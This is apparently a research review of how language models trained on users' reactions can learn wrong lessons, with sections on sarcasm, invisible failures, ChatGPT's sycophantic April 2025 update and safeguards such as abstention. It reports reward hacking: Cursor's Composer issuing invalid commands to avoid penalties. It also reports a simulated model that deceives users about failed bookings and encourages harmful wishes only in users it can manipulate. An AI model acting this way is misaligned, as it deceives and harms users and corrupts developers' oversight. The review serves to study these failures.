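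Misread reactions could follow either pattern, depending on whether the model finds a reliable way to earn thanks without solving the problem.

### Experiments with people's reactions

A model can learn from the reactions of real people. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers describe abstract shapes to an 8-billion-parameter model, which had to select the right ones from a set of ten. After each round of games, the original version of the model labelled the moves based on the workers' replies, and the researchers trained the playing model on the moves labelled positive. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%. An untrained model still won only 33% of its games in the last round, so the improvement didn't simply come from workers giving better instructions.

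The reader made few serious mistakes. Human annotators judged that more than 90% of the moves it labelled positive had drawn a positive or neutral reaction. It was instructed to lean towards "negative" when a reply sounded neutral. The task also made reactions easier to interpret, because workers could see the selected shapes and had to correct mistakes, rather than politely accept them, to win.

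Chen and colleagues used a much larger training set than Kongsilp's, with roughly 2,400 turns per round. For their most successful method, they also restarted training each round from the original model, using all the data collected so far. An early misreading would therefore have become a smaller part of the training data over time, whereas Kongsilp's assistant carried its changed parameters into the next day.

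Learning was uneven, even with an accurate reader of reactions. The best method stalled in rounds 4 and 5 before improving again. A method that also trained on negative reactions got worse in rounds 2 and 3 and began to produce meaningless commands such as "Deselect select". The researchers suspect that repeatedly fine-tuning the same model was the cause, so this isn't clear evidence that misreading reactions harms a model.

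A chat model in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) learned from users' heart reactions to say goodbye too often. People tended to add a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. When the researchers trained the model to earn more hearts, the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version trained most heavily for hearts. In one conversation, it answered "Bye!" turn after turn. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The hearts may have been sincere, but they didn't always show what users thought of the specific message they were attached to.

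Kleine Buening and colleagues tested how quickly a model adapts when a user's reactions change. They trained Qwen3-4B to write summaries for a simulated user who wanted them short, casual and suitable for beginners. After 250 interactions, the user began to want the opposite, and the model soon reversed its style. Later reactions can therefore undo a temporary misreading, but the result also suggests that consistently misread reactions could change a model quickly. In a related test, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions.

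The researchers acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's insincere votes can lastingly change a model for everyone if developers train on them. Manipulating explicit feedback is different from misunderstanding an honest user, but either can put a false verdict into the training data.

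Bad feedback can also hurt a model after training. In *FOSSIL* (2025), agents that had learned to use verbal feedback during tasks performed very badly when researchers replaced the feedback with random sentences. Agents that had also learned to predict the feedback kept 70–80% of their performance. This shows how much a trained agent may depend on feedback, but it doesn't show what the agent would learn from misread reactions.

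### Are larger models safer?

Nobody has repeated Kongsilp's WebShop experiment with a large model. A 1.7-billion-parameter version collapsed in his customer-service experiment, but the users in that experiment sincerely thanked it for failures they couldn't see. Most of the other experiments here used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

Models of similar size can differ widely in how much reward error they tolerate. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a maths test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 76% after normal training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

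A more capable assistant would have some protection because it would fail less often. If it completed a purchase on 98% of Kongsilp's 30 daily tasks, it would receive a polite give-up only about once every three days, along with many genuine successes. But its remaining failures might be harder to notice. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, an automatic checker without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Users may also miss more of a stronger model's errors, and they would then be sincere when they thanked it for a wrong answer.

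## When does a correctly read reaction still teach the wrong lesson?

A reaction shows at most what a user thinks of an answer, and that opinion can be a poor guide to what the model should learn. The user may not know that the task failed, may overlook an error or not bother to mention it, may be pleased with an answer that the system shouldn't have given, or may want something that other users don't. Even perfect sarcasm detection wouldn't fix these problems, because none of these users is being sarcastic.

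The table shows how each could happen with a project plan.

| Situation | User's reaction | Evidence that would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant says it has moved the dates in the team's shared calendar, but it hasn't | "Perfect, thanks!" | The calendar |
| One of the new dates falls on a public holiday | Asks about something else | A check of the plan |
| The user wanted false dates to hide a missed deadline from an auditor | "Exactly what I needed" | The request |
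| The plan is correct, but this user dislikes tables | "No tables, please" | Other users' reactions to similar plans |

### The user can't see the outcome

In the WebShop experiments, the simulated shoppers always knew what the assistant had bought. Kongsilp also tested the assistant on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. Gemini 3 Flash simulated the customers. The assistant, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, served 30 airline and retail customers each day.

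The judge that chose the nightly training examples was the benchmark's own check of the final database in some runs and the third version of Kongsilp's reader in the others. That reader first decides whether the customer has given a clear verdict. Each combination of model and judge had three 30-day runs.

The reader interpreted the customers correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. One customer asked the assistant to cancel all their upcoming flights. The assistant didn't complete the task, yet the customer replied, "C'est parfait. Merci pour votre aide." The reader gave this its top score with 99% confidence.

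The next table shows the share of exam tasks the assistant completed before training and on day 30. The assistant never practised the telecom tasks.

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, customers' reactions | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 23% → 4% |
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 23% → 13% |
| 0.6B, customers' reactions | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% | 21% → 15% |
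| 0.6B, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% | 21% → 13% |

Training on failures that customers thanked the model for probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 23% to 4%, because the larger model also got worse, ending at 13%, when it trained only on real successes. About three quarters of those successes were airline tasks, so the training may have narrowed the model's skills. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could also be chance. The airline results are clearer. All three runs that used the true outcome ended at 35%, while the runs that used customers' reactions ended at 6%, 0% and 0%.

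The smaller model didn't collapse. Kongsilp attributes this to it learning from only about two conversations a day, but the larger model learned from only slightly more (232 against 212 over three runs). The difference between them is still unexplained.

Before any training, Kongsilp had the reader judge how 292 conversations ended. It accepted 34, but 20 of those were failures. The first three rows below are Kongsilp's figures, which use the 1.7B model's starting scores, and the last row is derived from them.

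| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 11% | 25% |
| Successes that the reader accepts | 50% | 6% |
| Failures that the reader accepts | 6% | 30% |
| Share of accepted conversations that failed | 49% | 94% |

In retail, customers were much more likely to express approval after a success than after a failure. Even so, about half of the accepted conversations would be failures, because the assistant failed so often. In airline, approval was five times as common after a failure than after a success. That may be because the right outcome of some airline tasks is a refusal, and a customer who has been refused has little reason to be grateful. These rates come from only 34 accepted conversations, but with two retail conversations for each airline one, they imply that about 73% of the accepted conversations would be failures, which is roughly in line with the 80% that Kongsilp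 later observed.

Checking the database would reveal these errors immediately. The assistant's record of its own actions would reveal some of them too, since the assistant can't have cancelled a flight if the record shows no cancellation request. Kongsilp's reader had neither the database nor the record. Where a developer can't check the outcome directly, later events may help, such as a returned item, a cancelled booking or a second call about the same problem. But this evidence may arrive long after the conversation.

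*RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the outcome before asking for feedback. An immediate rating depends partly on what the user expects to happen, and an assistant can raise those expectations by falsely claiming that it has cancelled the flights. Feedback given after the outcome is known doesn't reward such claims. The paper argues theoretically that this hindsight generally makes training less likely to reward the wrong behaviour. However, the simulation must be accurate to help. If it wrongly assumes that the flights were cancelled, the simulated customer will still give positive feedback.

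### The user doesn't notice, or says nothing

Some errors are visible in the answer, but the user misses them or leaves without complaining. To estimate how common this is, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 English WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote most of the answers.

First, three newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) tagged each conversation for 50 possible features of the assistant's messages and 13 of the user's, such as a factual error or an expression of frustration. Then Opus received a short report of the tags, without the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

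Opus found a failure in 63% of the conversations:

| Kind of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible: the user doesn't react to it | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible: the user reacts to it | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed: the user reacts to some problems but not others | 5,557 | 9% |

Three types of invisible failure were the most common, and one conversation could contain several. They affect training differently:

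- In a *walkaway*, the conversation ends with the user's problem unsolved and no complaint. A cautious reader would abstain, so the model learns nothing. A system that treats the absence of a complaint as approval would reward the failure.
- In a *silent mismatch*, the assistant gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant. If the user carries on without comment, some systems would count that as a positive reaction.
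- In a *confidence trap*, the assistant states something false with confidence and the user accepts it. The user may thank the assistant or build on the false claim. A reader would correctly label this as approval, and the model would learn to repeat the error.

The 79% figure is high partly because users sent only one message in 63% of the WildChat conversations, and so had no chance to react in words. Potts and Sudhof found that 50% of failures were invisible in conversations with more than one user message, which is the more relevant figure for a system that learns from replies.

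The failure rate is uncertain. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed closely on whether a conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible when both worked from the tags (kappa 0.84), but less so when they worked from the conversations themselves (kappa 0.62). Agreement may have been higher with the tags partly because both models were given the same simplified report, which would make them agree even where the tags were wrong. The models agreed only moderately on one of the most important tags, whether an answer contained a factual error (kappa 0.49). Walkaways are also hard to identify, because a user who got a good answer may also leave without saying anything.

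Newer models fail less often. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer the requests from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, and the same three types were the most common.

This is good evidence of progress but weak evidence about visibility. No user saw the new answers, so nobody could have complained about them. The annotating models were also judging their own answers, or those of similarly capable models, and may have missed errors they would make themselves.

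#### Who complains

Certain kinds of user make a disproportionate share of the complaints. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how skilfully people used the chatbot in about 27,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 to 2025. After excluding two large groups of unusual conversations, they found failures in 24% of the least skilled users' conversations and 64% of the most skilled users', who attempted harder tasks. But 85.6% of the least skilled users' failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% of the most skilled users'.

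For every 1,000 conversations in each group, this means:

| | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 240 | 640 |
| Failures that the user reacts to, at least in part | 35 | 499 |

The most skilled users had less than three times as many failures as beginners but reacted to about 14 times as many. A model trained on complaints would learn much more from each skilled user's conversation, and could keep failing beginners in ways they don't report. The comparison is partly circular, because questioning and refining answers counted as signs of skill. The circularity matters less for training, because complaints still come mainly from people who push back, whatever their reason.

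The topic also matters. In the larger study, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell when something doesn't work, while silent mismatches were associated with creative writing.

Each type of invisible failure takes different evidence to detect. A developer could find a confidence trap by checking the answer against reliable sources, even if the user was delighted with it. A silent mismatch is harder to find because the answer may be correct, so the developer needs to know what the user wanted, perhaps by asking whether the answer solved the problem. A useful clue to a walkaway is whether the user comes back later with the same question.

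### The user wants something the system shouldn't give

Users sometimes praise a model for breaking its rules. Liu and colleagues used an automatic detector to score the toxicity of 6,000 user requests from WildChat and LMSYS. Each dataset supplied 1,000 requests whose answers drew praise, 1,000 whose answers drew complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. In both datasets, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others.

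In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise the model for not refusing an inappropriate request. Many of the praised requests in LMSYS were attempts at *jailbreaking*, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Some users praised the model to encourage it to go further. A reader could correctly recognise the approval and still give a high reward to a harmful answer.

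Praise can still be useful. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were the best written on average, perhaps because users appreciated good answers to specific, difficult questions. Many LMSYS users were there to test models, which may explain why jailbreaks were more prominent there.

Learning only from complaints creates the opposite problem, because users also complain when a model rightly refuses. Such complaints are uncommon. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common among answers that drew complaints as among the rest. But the WildReward results showed that about 572 labels based on such complaints were enough to make a reward model score refusals lower.

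To get those labels, Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b check the answers that users had rejected or corrected. If the assistant had refused a request, gpt-oss-120b also classified the request as harmful or safe. A complaint about a refusal was unjustified if the request was harmful, but could be justified if it was safe.

The researchers also tried not relabelling neutral messages as positive, with and without the refusal check. The table shows how often each version of the 4-billion-parameter reward model ranked the right answer first.

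| Training data | Refusing is right | Answering is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| No refusal check | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| No relabelling of neutral messages | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Neither step | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Refusals have a distinctive style, and users rarely thank a model for one, so a reward model can easily learn that refusals are bad. The refusal check raised the score for correct refusals by 62 points with the relabelling and by 29 without it. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because leaving out only the relabelling, which wasn't meant to affect refusals, also lowered the score by 22 points.

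The check also worsened results on safe requests, as the last column shows. Scores for chat, maths and code changed by no more than about a point, so a developer who tested only those skills would have missed both effects.

Checking the request itself against the system's rules, regardless of how the user felt about the answer, reveals these errors. Peng and colleagues applied their check only to complaints, so praise for a harmful answer would have kept its high score. A full check would need to cover praise too, and to consider the earlier conversation, since a harmless-looking "great, now the next step" may continue a harmful request.

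### The verdict is personal

A sincere, reasonable complaint can be understood correctly and still be a bad lesson for everyone else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as a filter, and it classified 47.9% of real complaints as relevant to all users. Factual errors, faulty logic and missing essentials counted as general, but matters of taste and details of one person's situation, such as wanting a vegan recipe, did not.

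A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions and judged 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect. The annotator didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest. This suggests that a model can often separate general complaints from personal ones, although the 47.9% depends on how the researchers distinguished the two.

Peng and colleagues found far fewer personal complaints than Don-Yehiya and colleagues did. While preparing a test set of about 1,000 reactions, two of them independently flagged complaints that reflected only personal preference. They removed any that either had flagged, which left 948. Part of the gap may come from what each team counted as a complaint, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues included rephrased requests and requests for clarification. Peng and colleagues don't describe filtering their training data this way, so it probably still contained personal complaints.

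Complaints about personal preferences can outweigh the opinions of satisfied users, who usually say nothing. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a pasta recipe and all get the same one, which suits 950 of them. The other 50 say they wanted a vegan recipe. If about 1% of the satisfied users express thanks, the log will contain about 10 positive reactions and 50 negative ones. If these are scored as +1 and −1, the average measured reward is about −0.67, whereas the average over all 1,000 users would be 0.9. Every label is correct, but training on them would discourage a recipe that suited 95% of the people who asked.

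A filter that considers one complaint at a time can also be too strict. The instructions for Gemini gave "Make it shorter" as an example of a personal request, which is a sensible way to treat it if one user in a hundred asks. But if half of all users ask, the answers are probably too long, and the filter would discard the requests that show this.

Other users' reactions to similar answers would help tell these situations apart. Peng and colleagues found that, with the same amount of training data, reward models did better when the data came from ten times as many people. This may be because individual tastes cancel out, but a wider range of topics could also explain the improvement.

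A system could instead apply a personal complaint only to the user who made it, as in methods that build a profile of each person's preferences. It would then have to determine whether the preference lasts. Someone who asks for a vegan recipe may be vegan or may be cooking for a guest, and only their other conversations are likely to show which.

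## Which products have misread their users' satisfaction?

The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI thinks training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes contributed to the problem. Those votes were explicit feedback, and sarcasm played no part. Other live systems have taken jokes or insults at face value, but those mistakes spoiled a reply or a search result and didn't change what a model learned. No company seems to have reported that misread sarcasm corrupted its training.

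### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

OpenAI described the episode in two posts, on 29 April and 2 May. The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, changed ChatGPT's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

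An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' votes, and a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. If votes make up a share w of the total, the flattering answer wins when

0.7(1 − w) + 0.8w > 0.9(1 − w) + 0.5w

which happens once w passes 0.4. Two changes that each moved a quarter of the weight towards approval would be safe separately, but together they would reverse the order. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights or the effect of removing the votes alone, so nobody outside the company can say how much the votes contributed.

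Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and it had just trained the model to get more thumbs-up votes. The trial was therefore likely to produce a good result whether or not the answers had become more useful.

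The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier of the two posts, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer when they read it. A person who enjoys being told that a rash plan is brilliant may sincerely give a thumbs-up and regret the plan a week later. Interpreting every vote correctly wouldn't have prevented the mistake, which was to treat momentary approval as lasting satisfaction.

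OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but it didn't promise to stop training on votes. It said it would block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even when user trials went well. It also promised an optional early testing phase, more attention to expert testers and clearer announcements of small updates.

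### Learning which users to manipulate

Some months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had studied the same pressure in simulation. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its answers. They then trained it with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process with the updated model. They used four settings:

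| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, or discourage the trip |
| Advice | The user trying something harmful and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user | Endorse even extreme views |

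The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, users couldn't see the error, so their approval was as sincere as that of Kongsilp's airline customers.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Only some were "gameable", meaning that a harmful answer could win their approval. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else suitable advice. It used background details about each user to tell the groups apart, and could still do so when those details didn't describe anyone as gullible.

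The small share offers little protection because of how the average reward works. If s is the share of gameable users, the average is

s × (reward from gameable users) + (1 − s) × (reward from the others)

A model that must treat all users alike does best by pleasing the majority. If it can tell the groups apart, it can choose the best answers for each separately, so the best answer for gameable users is the same whether they make up 2% or 50% of all users. A smaller group only gives the model fewer examples to learn from.

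Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 20 with them. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with that share of gameable users scored no worse than the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, with mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

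The experiment involved no real people, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They call the advice setting unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in products.

A later study with similar settings, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), found that safety training can reduce or increase the harmful behaviour, depending on the design of the setting. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined training in which an automated judge grades the answers instead of users. This training could also make the model more sycophantic when the grading instructions treated validation or deference as signs of a supportive answer.

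### Jokes and insults taken at face value

On 14 February 2013, American Airlines thanked a man on Twitter for his support after he called it "the largest, sh---iest airline in the world". The airline later deleted the reply. Business Insider's *American Airlines Will Respond To Every Tweet* (2013) attributed the reply to a "robo-tweet", and people have since cited the exchange as an example of software misreading a customer.

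The article gives no evidence that software wrote the reply, and the airline's accounts suggest that an employee did. In Skift's *The secret to American Airlines' customer service success on Twitter*, published shortly before, the airline said that nine employees answered customers' messages. PR Daily's *American Airlines responds to every tweet with original, non-scripted answers* reports that they wrote each response by hand. A hurried employee could have made the same mistake. The message was also an open insult, so if software did misread it, sarcasm wasn't the cause.

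Google's case did involve sarcasm. In May 2024, one of its AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of search results, suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Lifehacker reports that users traced the advice to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Another overview answered a question about how many rocks to eat by drawing on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website.

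These were failures of retrieval. Google's *AI Overviews* explains that the system finds web pages relevant to a search and bases its summary on them. Hardly anyone had written seriously about eating rocks, so the satire was one of the few pages the system could find. Google responded by limiting its use of satire, humour and forum posts, and by showing fewer overviews for nonsensical questions. The model hadn't learned from the jokes, so Google had no training to undo, and the Reddit joke wasn't feedback on a Google answer.

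Google also says that overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million distinct searches where they appeared. That rate doesn't measure how often the system took a joke literally, since an answer can be absurd without breaking a policy.

Fortune (2024) reported in June that the glue advice still sometimes appeared, now with a news article about the original mistake as its source. A system can therefore repeat an error because people have written about it, even if nobody retrains the model.

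The developers of the Scottish telephone assistant, by contrast, anticipated the problem. Tom Hebner of NeuraFlash, the consultancy designing the assistant, told IBM that the client would have to do without sarcasm detection for now. He worried that callers would abandon a system that missed their sarcasm. IBM doesn't report any calls that went wrong.

### Products that train on users' reactions

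Misreading users' satisfaction can do more lasting damage in products that learn from their users. Meta and the coding company Cursor have both published details of such systems and found that their models had learned to exploit the feedback signals.

Meta's experiment with heart reactions, which taught its assistant to say goodbye too often, also shows that training for approval may gain a company little of it while making the product much less helpful. Meta chose hearts because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant a week or two later. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that in a live test, the version trained hardest for hearts received 28% more of them. That is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Its helpfulness score, from a model trained on annotators' judgments,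 fell by 16%.

Meta gave users' signals a smaller role in training the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several user reactions, but found the data too noisy to be the main reward, so they used trained annotators' preferences instead. To help select training examples, they used only the predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

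Under the second signal, a sarcastic reply counts as a good sign, as it did under the rule that treated any reply as positive and made BlenderBot more controversial and less friendly. Nie and colleagues don't report that problem, perhaps because the annotators' preferences mattered more.

Nie and colleagues' twelfth version failed for another reason. A reward model trained on conversations with the public scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to score well on one reward model instead of satisfying people, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

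Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement. But engagement measures how much people use a product, and someone may keep talking to a character because they are lonely or annoyed.

#### Cursor's coding models

Cursor makes a code editor, and its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. Pressing the Tab key accepts the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

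0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. Sarcasm can't corrupt this signal, because nobody presses Tab sarcastically. A programmer might still accept code with a bug they haven't noticed.

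Cursor's Composer model carries out longer tasks and holds conversations, so users' words matter more. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. According to Daily Dose of DS, the rewards depend on things like whether the user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up.

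In a live comparison, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. Cursor doesn't explain how it recognises a dissatisfied message or whether it checks for sarcasm, so the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups could mean that users complained less or that Cursor missed more of their complaints. The rise in retained edits makes real improvement more likely, since it doesn't depend on what users wrote. Composer also became about 10% faster, which may have made people more patient with it.

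Cursor's model Composer learned to exploit two loopholes in its rewards. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor began penalising invalid commands and changed the reward for edits.

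The first loophole affects any system that discards unclear reactions. If failures that draw a plain complaint are penalised and failures that draw an ambiguous reply are not, training favours the ambiguous kind, even though the model learns nothing from the discarded replies themselves.

### Why outsiders would rarely detect corrupted training

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that sarcasm does no harm, because companies disclose little about how they handle it. IBM asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about sarcasm detection for an article, and none of them replied.

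To prove that misread sarcasm had damaged a model, an investigator would need the original conversations, their labels and evidence of what the users meant. They would then need to train a second model on corrected labels and compare the two. Outsiders usually have only the finished product, so if an assistant deletes the dates from a project plan, they can't tell whether it learned this from sarcastic praise misread as sincere or never learned to edit plans properly.

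ChatGPT's flattery was easy to notice because it affected the tone of so many conversations. Misread sarcasm might only do damage in the few tasks where users tend to be sarcastic. Suppose that treating sarcastic praise as sincere raised the share of plans with missing dates from 1% to 1.2%. An outsider would need to test about 43,000 plans on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the result still wouldn't reveal the cause. With a new version every few hours, the old one might be gone before the test finished.

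Developers could also miss the damage from misreading users' satisfaction, even though they have the logs. OpenAI combined several changes in one update, which made it hard to separate their effects. If a company uses the same model to interpret feedback for training and to count complaints, any sarcasm the model misclassifies as praise will also be missing from the complaint count.

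## Which safeguards keep misread reactions out of training?

Abstention, which means leaving unclear reactions unlabeled, has the best evidence. In Kongsilp's shopping experiments, a system that abstained mistook far fewer users who had politely given up for satisfied ones. Other safeguards check a reaction against the user's explanation, a file or other people's reactions, and some only limit the damage from misread reactions that reach training. No published experiment seems to show that any of these safeguards keeps sarcastic reactions out of a model's training.

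### Abstaining when the verdict is unclear

Kongsilp's second reader asked only how good the result was. Warm thanks after a failure contains no complaint, so it could pass as approval. The third version asks two questions:

1. Is this a clear verdict on the result? Thanks for trying, sarcasm, hedging, settling and silence all count as unclear.
2. If so, what score does the user give the result?

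The reader abstains unless it gives a probability of at least 0.80 to "clear" and at least 0.70 to the score. Kongsilp chose these thresholds on 2,000 reactions set aside for this. The thresholds limited false accepts to 3%, counting unclear reactions that the reader took as approval, while keeping as much real approval as possible.

Both versions then labelled the same reactions, recorded during the earlier shopping runs:

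| | Second reader | Third reader |
|---|---|---|
| Give-ups and polite complaints taken as success | 15.8% | 1.0% |
| Plain acceptances taken as approval | 70% | 59% |

A plain acceptance was about four times as likely as a give-up or polite complaint to count as approval with the second reader, and nearly 60 times as likely with the third. However, the comparison favours the third reader, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide includes an example almost identical to the give-up that had caused the problem.

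Four of the five runs with the third reader scored 53–60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached by training on the true outcome. The fifth fell to zero after learning from a single give-up on the first night. One such failure isn't surprising even at a 1% error rate, because with about 12 give-ups on the first day of each run, the chance of at least one misreading across the five runs is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

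The four good runs then fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60. Few of their lessons were wrong (2–10% were failures), but the assistant learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the true outcome was the judge. It missed nearly nine in ten of its own successes. This shortage of lessons may explain the decline, but runs with the first reader had even fewer lessons and mostly kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

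The simulated shoppers were never sarcastic, so these runs don't show how the third reader handles sarcasm. It may misread sarcasm because its training labels came from Qwen3-32B, which approved about half of its own sarcastic examples. The reader also isn't given the assistant's work, so it can't detect that "exactly what I needed" follows a plan without dates.

A stricter approach is to learn nothing from praise alone. The labelling instructions in *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), which builds coding tests from conversations, count thanks as positive only if it clearly refers to the usefulness of the answer. That excludes "thanks for trying" but would let a sarcastic "exactly what I needed" through. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) goes further and does not let its model extract a rule from a satisfied user who makes no specific suggestion. Li and colleagues similarly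 discard any reaction that doesn't request a change. Under either of these last two rules, the model learns nothing from bare sarcastic praise, even if the reader misses the sarcasm, but it also learns nothing from bare sincere praise.

### Asking the user

The assistant could ask the user about an ambiguous reaction. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to classify the turns in WildChat and Bing Chat conversations. Users clarified something in 6% of their turns, and the assistants did so in 2% of theirs.

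In a third set of conversations, a person played the assistant and also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns, so these results don't show that chatbots ask less than a human assistant would. However, the chatbots had more reason to ask, because their users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of turns, compared with 3% for users of the human assistant.

The chatbots in those logs were older OpenAI models, and newer models vary widely in how often they ask for clarification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where models operated a computer for simulated users, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification on 23% of information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 12%, while every other model asked on 5%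 or fewer. Only 24% of all the models' questions concerned something the user had left out, and 53% concerned something the user had already stated. These studies all measured questions about the request, so they don't show how often a model would ask about an ambiguous reaction.

#### How to word the question

Asking about the result is safer and more useful than asking "Were you being sarcastic?", which questions the user's tone and might offend someone who was sincere. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that when people asked for clarification in a shared task, they usually acted first and then asked whether they had done it correctly. After returning the project plan, an assistant could likewise say, "Every task should now be a week later. Do the dates look right?"

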